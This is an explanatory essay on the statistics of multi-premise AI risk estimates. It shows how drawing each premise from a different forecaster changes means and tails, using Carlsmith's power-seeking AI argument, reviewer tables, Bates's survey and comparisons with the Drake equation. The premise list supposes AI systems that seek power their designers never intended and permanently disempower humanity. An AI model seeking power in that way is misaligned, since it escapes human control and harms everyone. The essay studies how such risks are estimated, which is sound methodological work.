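# Drawing each premise from a different forecaster: how independent sampling changes estimates of AI risk

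## Premises, forecasters and three meanings of correlation

Analysts often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe by splitting the path to catastrophe into premises. They give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply these probabilities together. One person can do this alone, but when a panel answers the same questions, the analyst also has to combine their answers into one estimate.

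Some analysts do this by simulation. The computer draws one panel member's answer at random, separately for each premise, multiplies the answers, and repeats this thousands of times. A single product can combine a pessimist's answer on one premise with an optimist's answer on the next, even though quite possibly nobody on the panel believes that combination. How much this distorts the results depends on whether people who answer high on one premise also tend to answer high on the others. If they do, separate draws change both the average estimate and how often very high or very low estimates occur.

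A forecaster is anyone who supplied probabilities for the premises, whether a reviewer, an expert or a survey respondent. The response table has one row per forecaster and one column per premise. A forecaster's joint view is all the probabilities in their row, taken together.

### Six premises

A widely discussed argument of this form comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have, and it covers the period up to 2070. These are the premises, with the probabilities he gave in April 2021:

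1. Timelines (65%). It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks conferring real power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.
2. Incentives (80%). There are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
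3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%). Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%). The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
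6. Catastrophe (95%). This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity.

Every premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones. The 40% on alignment difficulty, for example, applies only if APS systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong.

That is why multiplying is legitimate. Picture 1,000 possible futures. APS systems become feasible in 650 of them, and 80% of those 650, or 520, also have strong incentives. Alignment is hard in 40% of the 520, which leaves 208. High-impact failures follow in about 135, disempowerment in about 54 and catastrophe in about 51. So the answer is about 5%. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

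P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

This is the chain rule of probability. It doesn't assume that the premises are independent, but each number must be conditional on all the premises before it. For example, in an appendix to the same report, Carlsmith drops the incentives premise, so that alignment difficulty is conditional on timelines alone. His probability for it falls from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look worth deploying. Using that 35% in the six-premise chain would give 4.5% instead of 5.1%.

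He had misgivings about the format because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises makes the product too low. Catastrophe could also happen even if some premise is false, so the product is strictly a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still treats the argument as a leading statement of the case for concern, and attacks the reasoning behind two of its premises. He restates the premises as unconditional claims. This is fine for disputing them one at a time, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would not give the correct probability that all of them are true.

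### The response table

Open Philanthropy sent the draft to outside reviewers, a mix of philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters, and asked each for a probability on every premise. Twelve agreed to make their answers public. Nine gave a usable number for all six premises, so with Carlsmith's own answers there are ten complete sets of estimates.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, as stated |
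|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
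| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anon 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace (incomplete) | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Soares (incomplete) | 85% | no answer | 95%, given timelines only | 95% for this and the next two together | – | – | above 77% |
| Anon 2 (incomplete) | above 99% (unclear) | 50% | no answer | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |

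Wallace's row has an estimate for every premise except the last. Soares gave estimates for his own argument, which has three premises instead of six. Anon 2 skipped the premise about alignment difficulty, gave only bounds for several others, and may have misread the catastrophe premise.

The last column gives each person's overall probability, which need not equal the product of the premise probabilities in that row, though it is close for most rows. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and Soares were the two reviewers who worried that long chains of premises push estimates too low.

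These numbers are rough. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for "a loose sense" of where each reviewer stood on claims it described as imprecise. Garfinkel replied that he was unsure which outcomes would count as permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith concedes that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, though one person can stick to the same interpretation throughout.

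They are also old. Carlsmith's row dates from April 2021, and Levinstein, the latest reviewer in the public collection, joined it in July 2023. The table is therefore not a current estimate of the risk from AI. It is useful here because it is small, public and complete enough to show how different ways of sampling the same answers change the resulting estimate.

### Three things called correlation

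In discussions of multi-premise estimates, "correlation" has at least three meanings, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

Dependence between events is a fact about the world, or about one person's model of it. For example, strong incentives to build APS systems make it more likely that someone deploys a dangerous one. Conditional probabilities capture this dependence, so a forecaster who conditions properly has already accounted for it.

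Conditioning properly is hard, though. Arbital's online reference article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's bid for the 2016 Republican nomination, which Silver divided into six stages. His figures implied that even after clearing the first four, Trump would have only a 50% chance at each of the last two, or 25% for both. The article argues that this was probably the mistake, because a candidate who has already surprised the forecaster four times is likely to be stronger than the forecaster thought. Carlsmith lists the same danger for his own argument. People may fail to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

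Within-forecaster correlation is the tendency of people who answer high on one premise to answer high (or low) on another. Kokotajlo gave 75% to alignment difficulty and 95% to disempowerment, while Garfinkel gave 15% and 30%. This is the correlation that separate draws remove. It is a property of a panel, so one forecaster's answers can't show it, and it would remain even if every forecaster conditioned perfectly. Garfinkel's 30% could follow correctly from his earlier premises, and Kokotajlo's 95% from his, and their answers would still differ in the same direction on both premises because they start from different views of the problem.

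The correlation can also be negative. Anon 1 gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if they did occur. The 10% came with optimism that warning signs and corrective feedback would stop trouble early. On that view, a failure causing a trillion dollars of damage would mean the safeguards had already broken down, so the 90% is consistent with the 10%, and either number makes much less sense without the other.

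Something similar can happen within one forecaster's estimates. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient to him. When he used low-end values for all six premises, and then high-end values, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions over the probabilities narrowed that range a bit, but he noted that it also "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". If a gloomy mood raises his answers on several premises at once, drawing each premise separately will rarely reproduce that set of high answers.

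Agreement between forecasters is a separate matter and concerns one column at a time. In nine of the ten complete rows, the estimate for catastrophe is 70% or more, whereas answers on alignment difficulty run from 0.1% to 80%. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them, and a panel recruited that way might agree because its members share a bias. No method of sampling from the panel will fix that, because the problem is who is on it.

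Shuffling the ten disempowerment answers randomly among the ten forecasters shows how agreement differs from within-forecaster correlation. The column still contains the same numbers, so agreement on disempowerment is unchanged. But Kokotajlo may now have Thorstad's 0.5%, and the shuffle removes any link between each person's disempowerment answer and the rest of their row.

### Averages and covariance

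The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. For 80% and 99% it is 89.5%.

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. In an example from the forum discussion *aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%, or odds of 4 to 1 and 99 to 1. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to odds gives the square root of 4 × 99, about 19.9. Odds of 19.9 to 1 are a probability of 95.2%.

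For small probabilities the gap reverses, and the arithmetic mean is higher than the geometric mean of odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put a claim at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The geometric mean is more appealing if each expert holds part of the evidence, but it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's 5% and Thorstad's 0.00002% have an arithmetic mean of about 2.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 0.01%, so reporting "the average" of this panel conveys little unless the analyst says which average was used.

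Covariance measures whether two columns move together. It is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. Suppose one forecaster answers 20% on each of two premises and another answers 80% on each. The products are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. Each column averages 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. If the first forecaster had answered 20% and 80%, and the second 80% and 20%, both products would be 0.16 and the covariance would be 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. The covariance changes because the same numbers in each column are paired differently.

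The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two columns' standard deviations, so it ranges from −1 to 1. It is useful for comparing pairs of premises, but covariance is the relevant measure for a product of probabilities because it is in the same units as the product.

### Three ways to fill in the premises

Independent sampling draws an answer for each premise separately from that premise's column, regardless of which forecaster gave it. Bates used this method on survey answers in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Each round produces a row of answers for a synthetic forecaster, and this combination usually doesn't match any real forecaster's answers.

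Whole-forecaster sampling draws one forecaster and uses that person's answers to every premise, so each product comes from a combination of views that someone actually held.

Explicit modelling keeps a separate distribution for each premise and adds a stated assumption about how the premises vary together. It often does this with a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence.

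## How independent sampling works and where it was used

Independent sampling needs only a table of forecasters' answers, with one column for each premise, and a source of random numbers. In each round, the analyst picks one answer from every column, with all the answers in a column equally likely, and records the product. After several thousand rounds, the analyst treats the products as a distribution and calculates its average, its median and the share of products below any threshold of interest.

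One round of sampling from the answers to Carlsmith's six premises might draw Thorstad's 75% for timelines, Nanda's 50% for incentives, Kokotajlo's 75% for alignment difficulty, Garfinkel's 50% for high-impact failures, Lifland's 80% for disempowerment and Tarsney's 80% for catastrophe. The product is 9%. If the round had drawn Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty instead, with the other five answers unchanged, the product would have been 0.012%.

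Ten complete rows and six columns allow a million (10⁶) combinations of picks, and at most ten of them belong to real people. Several forecasters gave identical numbers, so the million combinations make only 141,120 different rows. The chance that all six picks come from the same person is 1 in 100,000. On average, a synthetic forecaster mixes answers from between four and five people.

Extra rounds make the simulation more precise, but they don't add information about the premises. After 5,000 rounds, a share near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes. But the answers still come from the same ten people, and if pairing their answers at random was a mistake, more rounds won't correct it.

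### Synthetic estimates for the Drake equation

The method comes from a paper about aliens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, took up the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. People often approach this with the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, as a product of seven factors:

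N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the rate of star formation, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per system with planets. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets with life, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable. L is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts.

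Most users of the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that this creates the Fermi paradox. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then hold an average of 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range keeps the average at 100, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. A few low draws can make civilisations very rare, while a small number of very crowded galaxies keep the average up.

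For the real equation, they gathered dozens of published calculations, whose values for N ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. They generated "synthetic point estimates" by repeatedly picking a published value for each factor at random and multiplying the values together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the synthetic estimates were below one. The low tail covered more than 30 orders of magnitude, whereas the published totals spanned 11.

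Sandberg and colleagues say little about dependence. In their toy example, they stipulate that the factors are uncorrelated. In a footnote, they explain that they treat the Drake factors as uncorrelated throughout the main text because these were meant to represent independent groups of causes. They credit Häggström and Verendel with showing that enough correlation would affect the "Great Filter" argument, which infers from the lack of any sign of alien life that some step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. Verendel and Häggström, in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, examined whether discovering alien life would be bad news for humanity and found that the answer depended critically on the prior distribution. Sandberg and colleagues tried two sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts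 sterilising whole regions, and found that both had a modest effect.

Those are physical links between events. The values one author chooses for different factors may also be correlated, and the paper's own account of the literature gives two reasons to expect this. One is that the published totals seem to depend heavily on whether the author is an optimist or a pessimist. If so, high values for different factors tend to come from the same people, and picking each factor separately mixes optimists' values with pessimists' values.

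The other reason works in the opposite direction. Authors disagree about which requirements for life belong in n_e and which in f_l. An author with a strict definition of a habitable planet gives a low n_e and can give a high f_l, because planets that meet the definition are more likely to develop life. Combining that n_e with a low f_l from an author with a loose definition may count the same obstacle twice. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

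Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion doesn't rest on resampling alone. They also built distributions for the factors from their own reading of the science, which raised the probability that N is below one from 30% to 52%. Nearly all the uncertainty came from f_l, which they allowed to range over some 200 orders of magnitude. With every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, the probability was still 41%. Because f_l dominates to this extent, it hardly matters how the other factors correlate with it.

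### Bates's survey

Bates, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, extended the method to AI in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted to hear arguments against its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction substantially.

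Carlsmith's premises didn't quite fit the fund's question, so Bates wrote his own survey. He removed the timelines premise, since the fund asked about the risk given that AGI exists, and he dropped the 2070 deadline. He also added a premise to separate an AI that escapes control from one that somebody deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. He recruited respondents through the blog Astral Codex Ten and the forums LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum. Forty-two people responded, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

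| Premise, given all the ones above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real-world tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
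| The problem grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. A probability of 100% has infinite odds, so Bates changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%. Because he did not change any other answers, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more confident than one who wrote 100%. He considered this inelegant but harmless.

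He also acknowledged flaws in the survey. Respondents understood "alignment" differently. Some allowed for the chance that another disaster would wipe out humanity first, while others assumed that none would, which he thought made the answers slightly too high on average. Several wanted to give a distribution for a premise, but the form accepted only a single number.

He then ran 5,000 rounds of independent sampling. The 5,000 products had a geometric mean of odds of about 1.6%, the essay's headline figure, and an arithmetic mean of about 9.65%. About half the products were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

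His explanation is that high and low picks don't cancel out in a product. Four picks of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth pick of 100% leaves the product there, because multiplying by a probability can't raise it. So one low pick is usually enough to make the result low, and with six premises there are six chances to draw one. If a tenth of the answers in each column are very low, 47% of synthetic forecasters will have at least one.

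The arithmetic is right, and Bates ran some sensible checks on it. When he used only the self-described experts, 35% to 40% of the products were below 3%, which is fewer than in the full sample but still a lot. He also created an artificial panel by randomly changing each of Carlsmith's own estimates by at most 1%, twenty times, and the results clustered around Carlsmith's original product. That makes a simple programming error unlikely and confirms that the low results come from disagreement between forecasters on individual premises. But because the changes were random, the panel had no consistent pessimists or optimists whose estimates sampling could separate, so this check couldn't have revealed a problem with mixing different people's estimates.

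Bates warned in the essay's limitations that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In his example, the best route to AGI turns out to be simulating a human brain, which makes alignment easy because the system already has human values. The timing of AGI and the difficulty of alignment would then be linked, so the estimate drawn for one should affect the estimate drawn for the other.

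The example describes a fact about the world, but it also produces a correlation between people's answers when forecasters disagree about brain simulation, because those who expect it will differ from the rest of the panel on both premises. Bates tried a fix and concluded that the problem wasn't fatal, though solving it would take a better statistician than him. When he later multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the averages were higher than the synthetic ones.

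### Why 18.7% became 1.6%

The 18.7% and 1.6% figures summarise the answers in different ways, though Bates presents the fall from one to the other as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. He got 18.7% by averaging each column and multiplying the six averages, and 1.6% by multiplying each synthetic forecaster's six answers and averaging the products. He used the geometric mean of odds for both, and it gives very different results depending on whether it is applied before or after multiplying.

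Suppose that on each of six premises, half the panel answers 50% and the other half answers 99%. The geometric mean of odds for each premise is 91%, and multiplying the six gives 56%. Sampling independently from the same answers gives products with an arithmetic mean of 17% and a geometric mean of odds of 13%. Most of the fall, from 56% to 17%, does not depend on simulation, because the arithmetic mean for each premise is 74.5%, and multiplying six of those also gives 17%.

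Separate draws have zero covariance, so the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the columns' arithmetic means, apart from sampling noise. Bates would therefore have got close to 9.65% without random sampling, by multiplying the arithmetic means of the columns.

His column averages run from 57% to 97%. For probabilities this high, the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than the arithmetic mean, which raised the "naive" estimate to 18.7%. The products are mostly small, and for small probabilities the geometric mean of odds is lower than the arithmetic mean, which brought the headline estimate down to 1.6%. Both gaps exist only because the respondents disagreed, so Bates is right that the spread matters. But an analyst who used arithmetic means throughout would have found no fall in the estimate.

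The comparison with the Fermi paradox also fails here. Sandberg and colleagues were estimating the probability that the galaxy is empty, which is roughly e^(−N) when the expected number of civilizations is N. This probability is close to 1 when N is tiny and practically zero when N is 100, so the answer depends mostly on the share of draws with a tiny N, however large the average N is.

In the AI case, each product is already the probability of the event. If an analyst thinks 0% and 20% are equally likely to be the right figure, the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and the spread makes no difference to a bet on whether it happens. The share of products below 3% is still useful, for instance to someone deciding whether more research could settle which figure is right, but it isn't a reason to replace 9.65% with something lower. The share also describes combinations of opinions, and treating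 those as possible worlds assumes that the panel's disagreements match what is uncertain. Bates listed his reliance on survey answers as a main weakness.

### When each expert knows one part

There is a decent case for independent sampling when the premises belong to different disciplines. An economist may know a lot about the incentives to build AI systems and very little about whether engineers can align them. The economist's answer on alignment is mostly a guess, so keeping it paired with their answer on incentives adds little information. If every expert answers only in their own field, there are no joint views to preserve, and the analyst has to combine answers from different people. Independent sampling can also use incomplete sets of answers, such as Wallace's five out of six.

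In *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, a study at the US Environmental Protection Agency, Titus and Narayanan (1996) modeled how far climate change would raise the sea. Their model had 35 uncertain coefficients, and they asked twenty climate and ice researchers for probability distributions for the coefficients each had studied. Only Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, who answered jointly, covered everything needed for a projection.

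But Titus and Narayanan kept each reviewer's coefficients together. Each simulation took all the climate coefficients from one climate reviewer, all the Antarctic ones from one Antarctic reviewer and all the precipitation ones from one precipitation reviewer, which allowed about 200 combinations. They wanted to preserve the reviewers' "consistent visions", assuming that the relationships between one person's answers contain information even if that person never states them. For example, reviewers who expected less deep water to form in the ocean generally expected less warming in Greenland too. Only one of them had specified a correlation between the two, so drawing each coefficient separately would have lost the pattern among the rest.

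Mixing reviewers across fields was also safer in their model than it would be for most arguments about AI. The equations carried warming from the climate part into the ice part, so a simulation with more warming also put more heat on the ice, whoever had supplied the ice coefficients. The most important link between the fields therefore didn't depend on any one reviewer knowing both subjects. The combined result was a 50% chance that climate change would add more than 34 cm to sea level by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would add more than a metre.

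Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford, who reviewed the paper for the journal *Climatic Change*, recommended against publication unless Titus and Narayanan removed this combined result. She argued that they should weight models and parameter values rather than people, because when everyone has equal weight, adding one reviewer to the panel can change the answer. Titus and Narayanan conceded that their results depended on the panel. They replied that without a combined figure they would have had to publish some 200 distributions, which coastal planners would probably have averaged with equal weights anyway. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't answer her point about the panel.

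Correlation can matter even within a single part of the sea-level problem. A later study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, found that adding correlations between ice-sheet processes, including between their extreme outcomes, raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The argument from divided expertise gives only limited support to the AI estimates. Carlsmith's reviewers answered across the whole chain of premises, and ten complete sets of answers exist, so there are joint views to preserve, even if some answers fall outside the reviewer's expertise. Bates likewise asked every respondent about all six premises, and most didn't claim to be experts in any of them.

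An analyst could follow Titus and Narayanan more closely by recruiting specialists for each premise, but the conditional wording would cause problems. A security expert asked about disempowerment would have to assume that alignment proved hard and that deployed systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The alignment researcher who answered the earlier premise may have had a different kind of failure in mind, and no equation links their answers.

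## What is lost when answers from different people are combined

Probably nobody on the panel believes all of a synthetic forecaster's answers, but that doesn't make them incoherent in the sense used in probability theory. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues call a set of forecasts coherent if some joint probability distribution implies all of them. Answers from six different people can easily meet that standard.

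The earlier synthetic row, which combines answers from six reviewers (75%, 50%, 75%, 50%, 80% and 80%), gives a 25% chance that APS systems don't become feasible and a 37.5% chance that they do but the incentives to build them are weak. There is a 9.4% chance that the incentives are strong but alignment is manageable, and a 14.1% chance that alignment is hard but no high-impact failures occur. If such failures do occur, humanity either contains them (2.8%), loses power without an existential catastrophe (2.2%), or suffers the catastrophe (9%). These seven outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 100%, so they form a valid probability distribution. Any six numbers between 0% and 100% would also produce a valid distribution, because each conditional probability only splits the probability left over from the earlier premises.

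### Overlapping questions and lost views

Combined answers can be formally incoherent when the questions overlap, even if each person's own answers are coherent. If one person gives A a 20% chance and another gives "A and B" a 30% chance, no probability distribution fits both answers, because A happens in every future where A and B both happen. Predd and colleagues give an example with three judges who each skip a question. Alice puts p at 75% and q at 20%. Bob puts p at 60% and "p and q" at 40%. Chris puts both q and "p and q" at 0%. Each judge is coherent, but their average answers are 10% for q and 20% for "p and q", which is impossible.

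Predd and colleagues built a fast algorithm for repairing such cases. It searches for the coherent set of forecasts that changes the original answers least, measured by squared differences. In this example, the smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent is to set both q and "p and q" to 15%.

The same problem would arise with Carlsmith's reviewers if an analyst sampled their overall estimates as a seventh column. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, while Garfinkel put the overall risk at 0.4%. A synthetic forecaster with Kokotajlo's premises and Garfinkel's total would have a far lower probability for the catastrophe than for one particular route to it.

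Sampling only the six premises avoids this, so every synthetic forecaster passes a coherence check and the repair algorithm would have nothing to fix. But it loses the connection between each person's answers. Anon 1 gave 10% for high-impact failures and 90% for disempowerment, because on that view any failure big enough to count has already beaten the safeguards. Thorstad gave 30% and 0.5%, so he thought humanity would contain almost any failure of this kind. Their own products for the two premises are 9% and 0.15%. Joining Thorstad's 30% to Anon 1's 90% gives 27%, three times Anon 1's product. This combination passes the coherence check even though it applies an answer about failures that have beaten the safeguards to failures that Thorstad expected humanity to contain.

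### What happens to the mean

Write E[X] for the arithmetic mean of the panel's answers to premise X, and let a be the difference between one forecaster's answer and that mean. Do the same for premise Y, with b as the difference. The forecaster's product is then

XY = (E[X] + a)(E[Y] + b) = E[X]E[Y] + E[X]b + E[Y]a + ab

Averaging over the panel removes the two middle terms, because differences from a mean always average to zero. The average of ab is the covariance, which leaves

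E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Independent sampling pairs every a with every b equally often, so the ab terms also average to zero. As the number of rounds grows, the mean of the simulated products converges to E[X]E[Y], regardless of the covariance between X and Y in the panel.

If people who give high probabilities for one premise tend to give high probabilities for the other, the covariance is positive and the simulated mean is too low as a summary of the panel. If they tend to give low probabilities for the other, the covariance is negative and the mean is too high. These errors are relative to the panel's views, so if the panel is too pessimistic, a summary that is too low may happen to be closer to the truth.

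Independent sampling can raise the mean estimate when people's answers to different premises are negatively correlated. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 1.8%. One expects alignment to be easy, and gives 2% for alignment difficulty and 90% for disempowerment. The other expects alignment to be hard but any failure to be containable, and gives 90% for alignment difficulty and 2% for disempowerment. Independent sampling gives a mean of 21%, because a quarter of the synthetic forecasters get both 90% answers and end up at 81%. Those synthetic forecasters have lost the strong reason to doubt the argument that each real forecaster had.

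The size of the error depends on the spread of the answers as well as their correlation. With r for the correlation coefficient and s for the standard deviation of a column,

E[XY] / (E[X]E[Y]) = 1 + r × (s_X / E[X]) × (s_Y / E[Y])

If two premises have means of 90% and standard deviations of 5 percentage points, even a perfect correlation between them raises the mean product by only 0.3%. If they have means of 10% and standard deviations of 10 points, a correlation of 0.3 raises it by 30%. So drawing premises separately causes little error when nearly everyone considers them likely, but can cause a large error when some people say 1% and others 30%.

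With more premises, the analyst can apply the same identity one step at a time:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(XY, Z)

The last term is the covariance between a premise and the running product of the earlier ones, and correlations between pairs of premises don't fully determine it. Suppose one forecaster gives all three premises 80%, and each of three others gives 80% to a different premise and 20% to the remaining two. The answers to any two premises then have zero correlation, but the mean of the four forecasters' products is 15.2%, while the product of the mean answers is 12.5%. Zero correlations between pairs therefore don't prove that separate draws give the right mean, though they are reassuring.

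The lower number is still coherent. Predd and colleagues show that if everyone is coherent and forecasts the same events, the averages are coherent too, but an analyst still has to choose which probabilities to average. Suppose, as before, that one forecaster gives both premises 20% and the other gives both 80%. Averaging their probabilities for "premise 1" and "both premises" gives 50% and 34%. Averaging their probabilities for "premise 1" and "premise 2, given premise 1" gives 50% and 50%, which makes 25% for both premises. Both results are coherent, since each fits a joint distribution. The 34% implies a probability of 68% for premise 2 given premise 1, instead of 50%, because the 80% forecaster thought premise 1 more likely and so gets more weight once it is assumed true.

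### Why geometric means hide the problem

The geometric mean of n probabilities is the nth root of their product. It is the same under independent and whole-forecaster sampling because its logarithm is the average of the probabilities' logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of those sums doesn't depend on how the factors are paired. The 20% and 80% forecasters' own answers give products of 4% and 64%, whose geometric mean is 16%. Independent sampling gives 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%, whose geometric mean is also 16%.

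With the geometric mean, the analyst no longer has to worry about pairing, but the result is hard to interpret as a probability. The same two forecasters give the event a 96% and a 36% chance of not happening, and the geometric mean of those is 59%. Adding the 16% for the event happening gives 75%, when the two should total 100%.

The geometric mean of odds doesn't have this defect, but it is only roughly the same under both kinds of sampling. The logarithm of the odds of p is log p − log(1 − p), and pairing affects the average of log(1 − p) but not the average of log p. For the 20% and 80% forecasters, the geometric mean of odds gives 21.4% when each forecaster's answers are kept together and 18.5% when they are drawn separately. This gap is smaller than the one between the arithmetic means, which are 34% and 25%.

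When all the products are small, the two methods give nearly the same geometric mean of odds, because log(1 − p) is then close to zero. If every product is below 10%, the two means differ by at most a factor of about 1.1. Large differences come from forecasters whose own products are high.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, so it might change only a little if an analyst replaced his synthetic forecasters with the real respondents, even if the arithmetic mean changed a lot. A small change in the headline figure would therefore be weak evidence that the respondents' answers were uncorrelated.

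### Aida and Bjorn

A commenter on Bates's essay objected to drawing each premise separately, using a two-person example. Aida answers 10% on each of six premises, and Bjorn answers 99% on each. Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. An analyst who thinks each is equally likely to be right, and keeps each person's six answers together, gets an arithmetic mean of 47%.

Independent sampling gives each premise an average of 54.5%, and multiplying the six averages gives 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Of the 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of answers, 62 are views that neither Aida nor Bjorn holds.

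| Answers taken from Aida | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bjorn's own view) | 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 6 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.96% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.097% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.0098% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.00099% |
| 6 (Aida's own view) | 1 | 0.0001% |

More than half of the 2.6% comes from the one combination made up entirely of Bjorn's answers. That combination has a weight of one half when the analyst draws a person and uses all of their answers, but one sixty-fourth when the analyst draws each answer separately. Aida's combination loses weight in the same proportion, but this hardly affects the mean because the product of her answers is nearly zero.

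The comment set the 47% against 0.4%, not 2.6%. The 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds of Aida's and Bjorn's totals. Their odds are about one to a million and 16 to 1, and the square root of the product of these odds is about 0.004. No answer from Aida has been joined to an answer from Bjorn to get there. The comment treated taking a geometric mean and splitting the answers by premise as much the same move, but these are separate choices with separate effects:

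| Average used | Whole forecasters | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.097% | 0.097% |

Changing only the sampling lowers the estimate from 47% to 2.6%, while changing only the average lowers it to 0.4%. Whether 47% or 0.4% is right therefore depends mostly on which average is appropriate.

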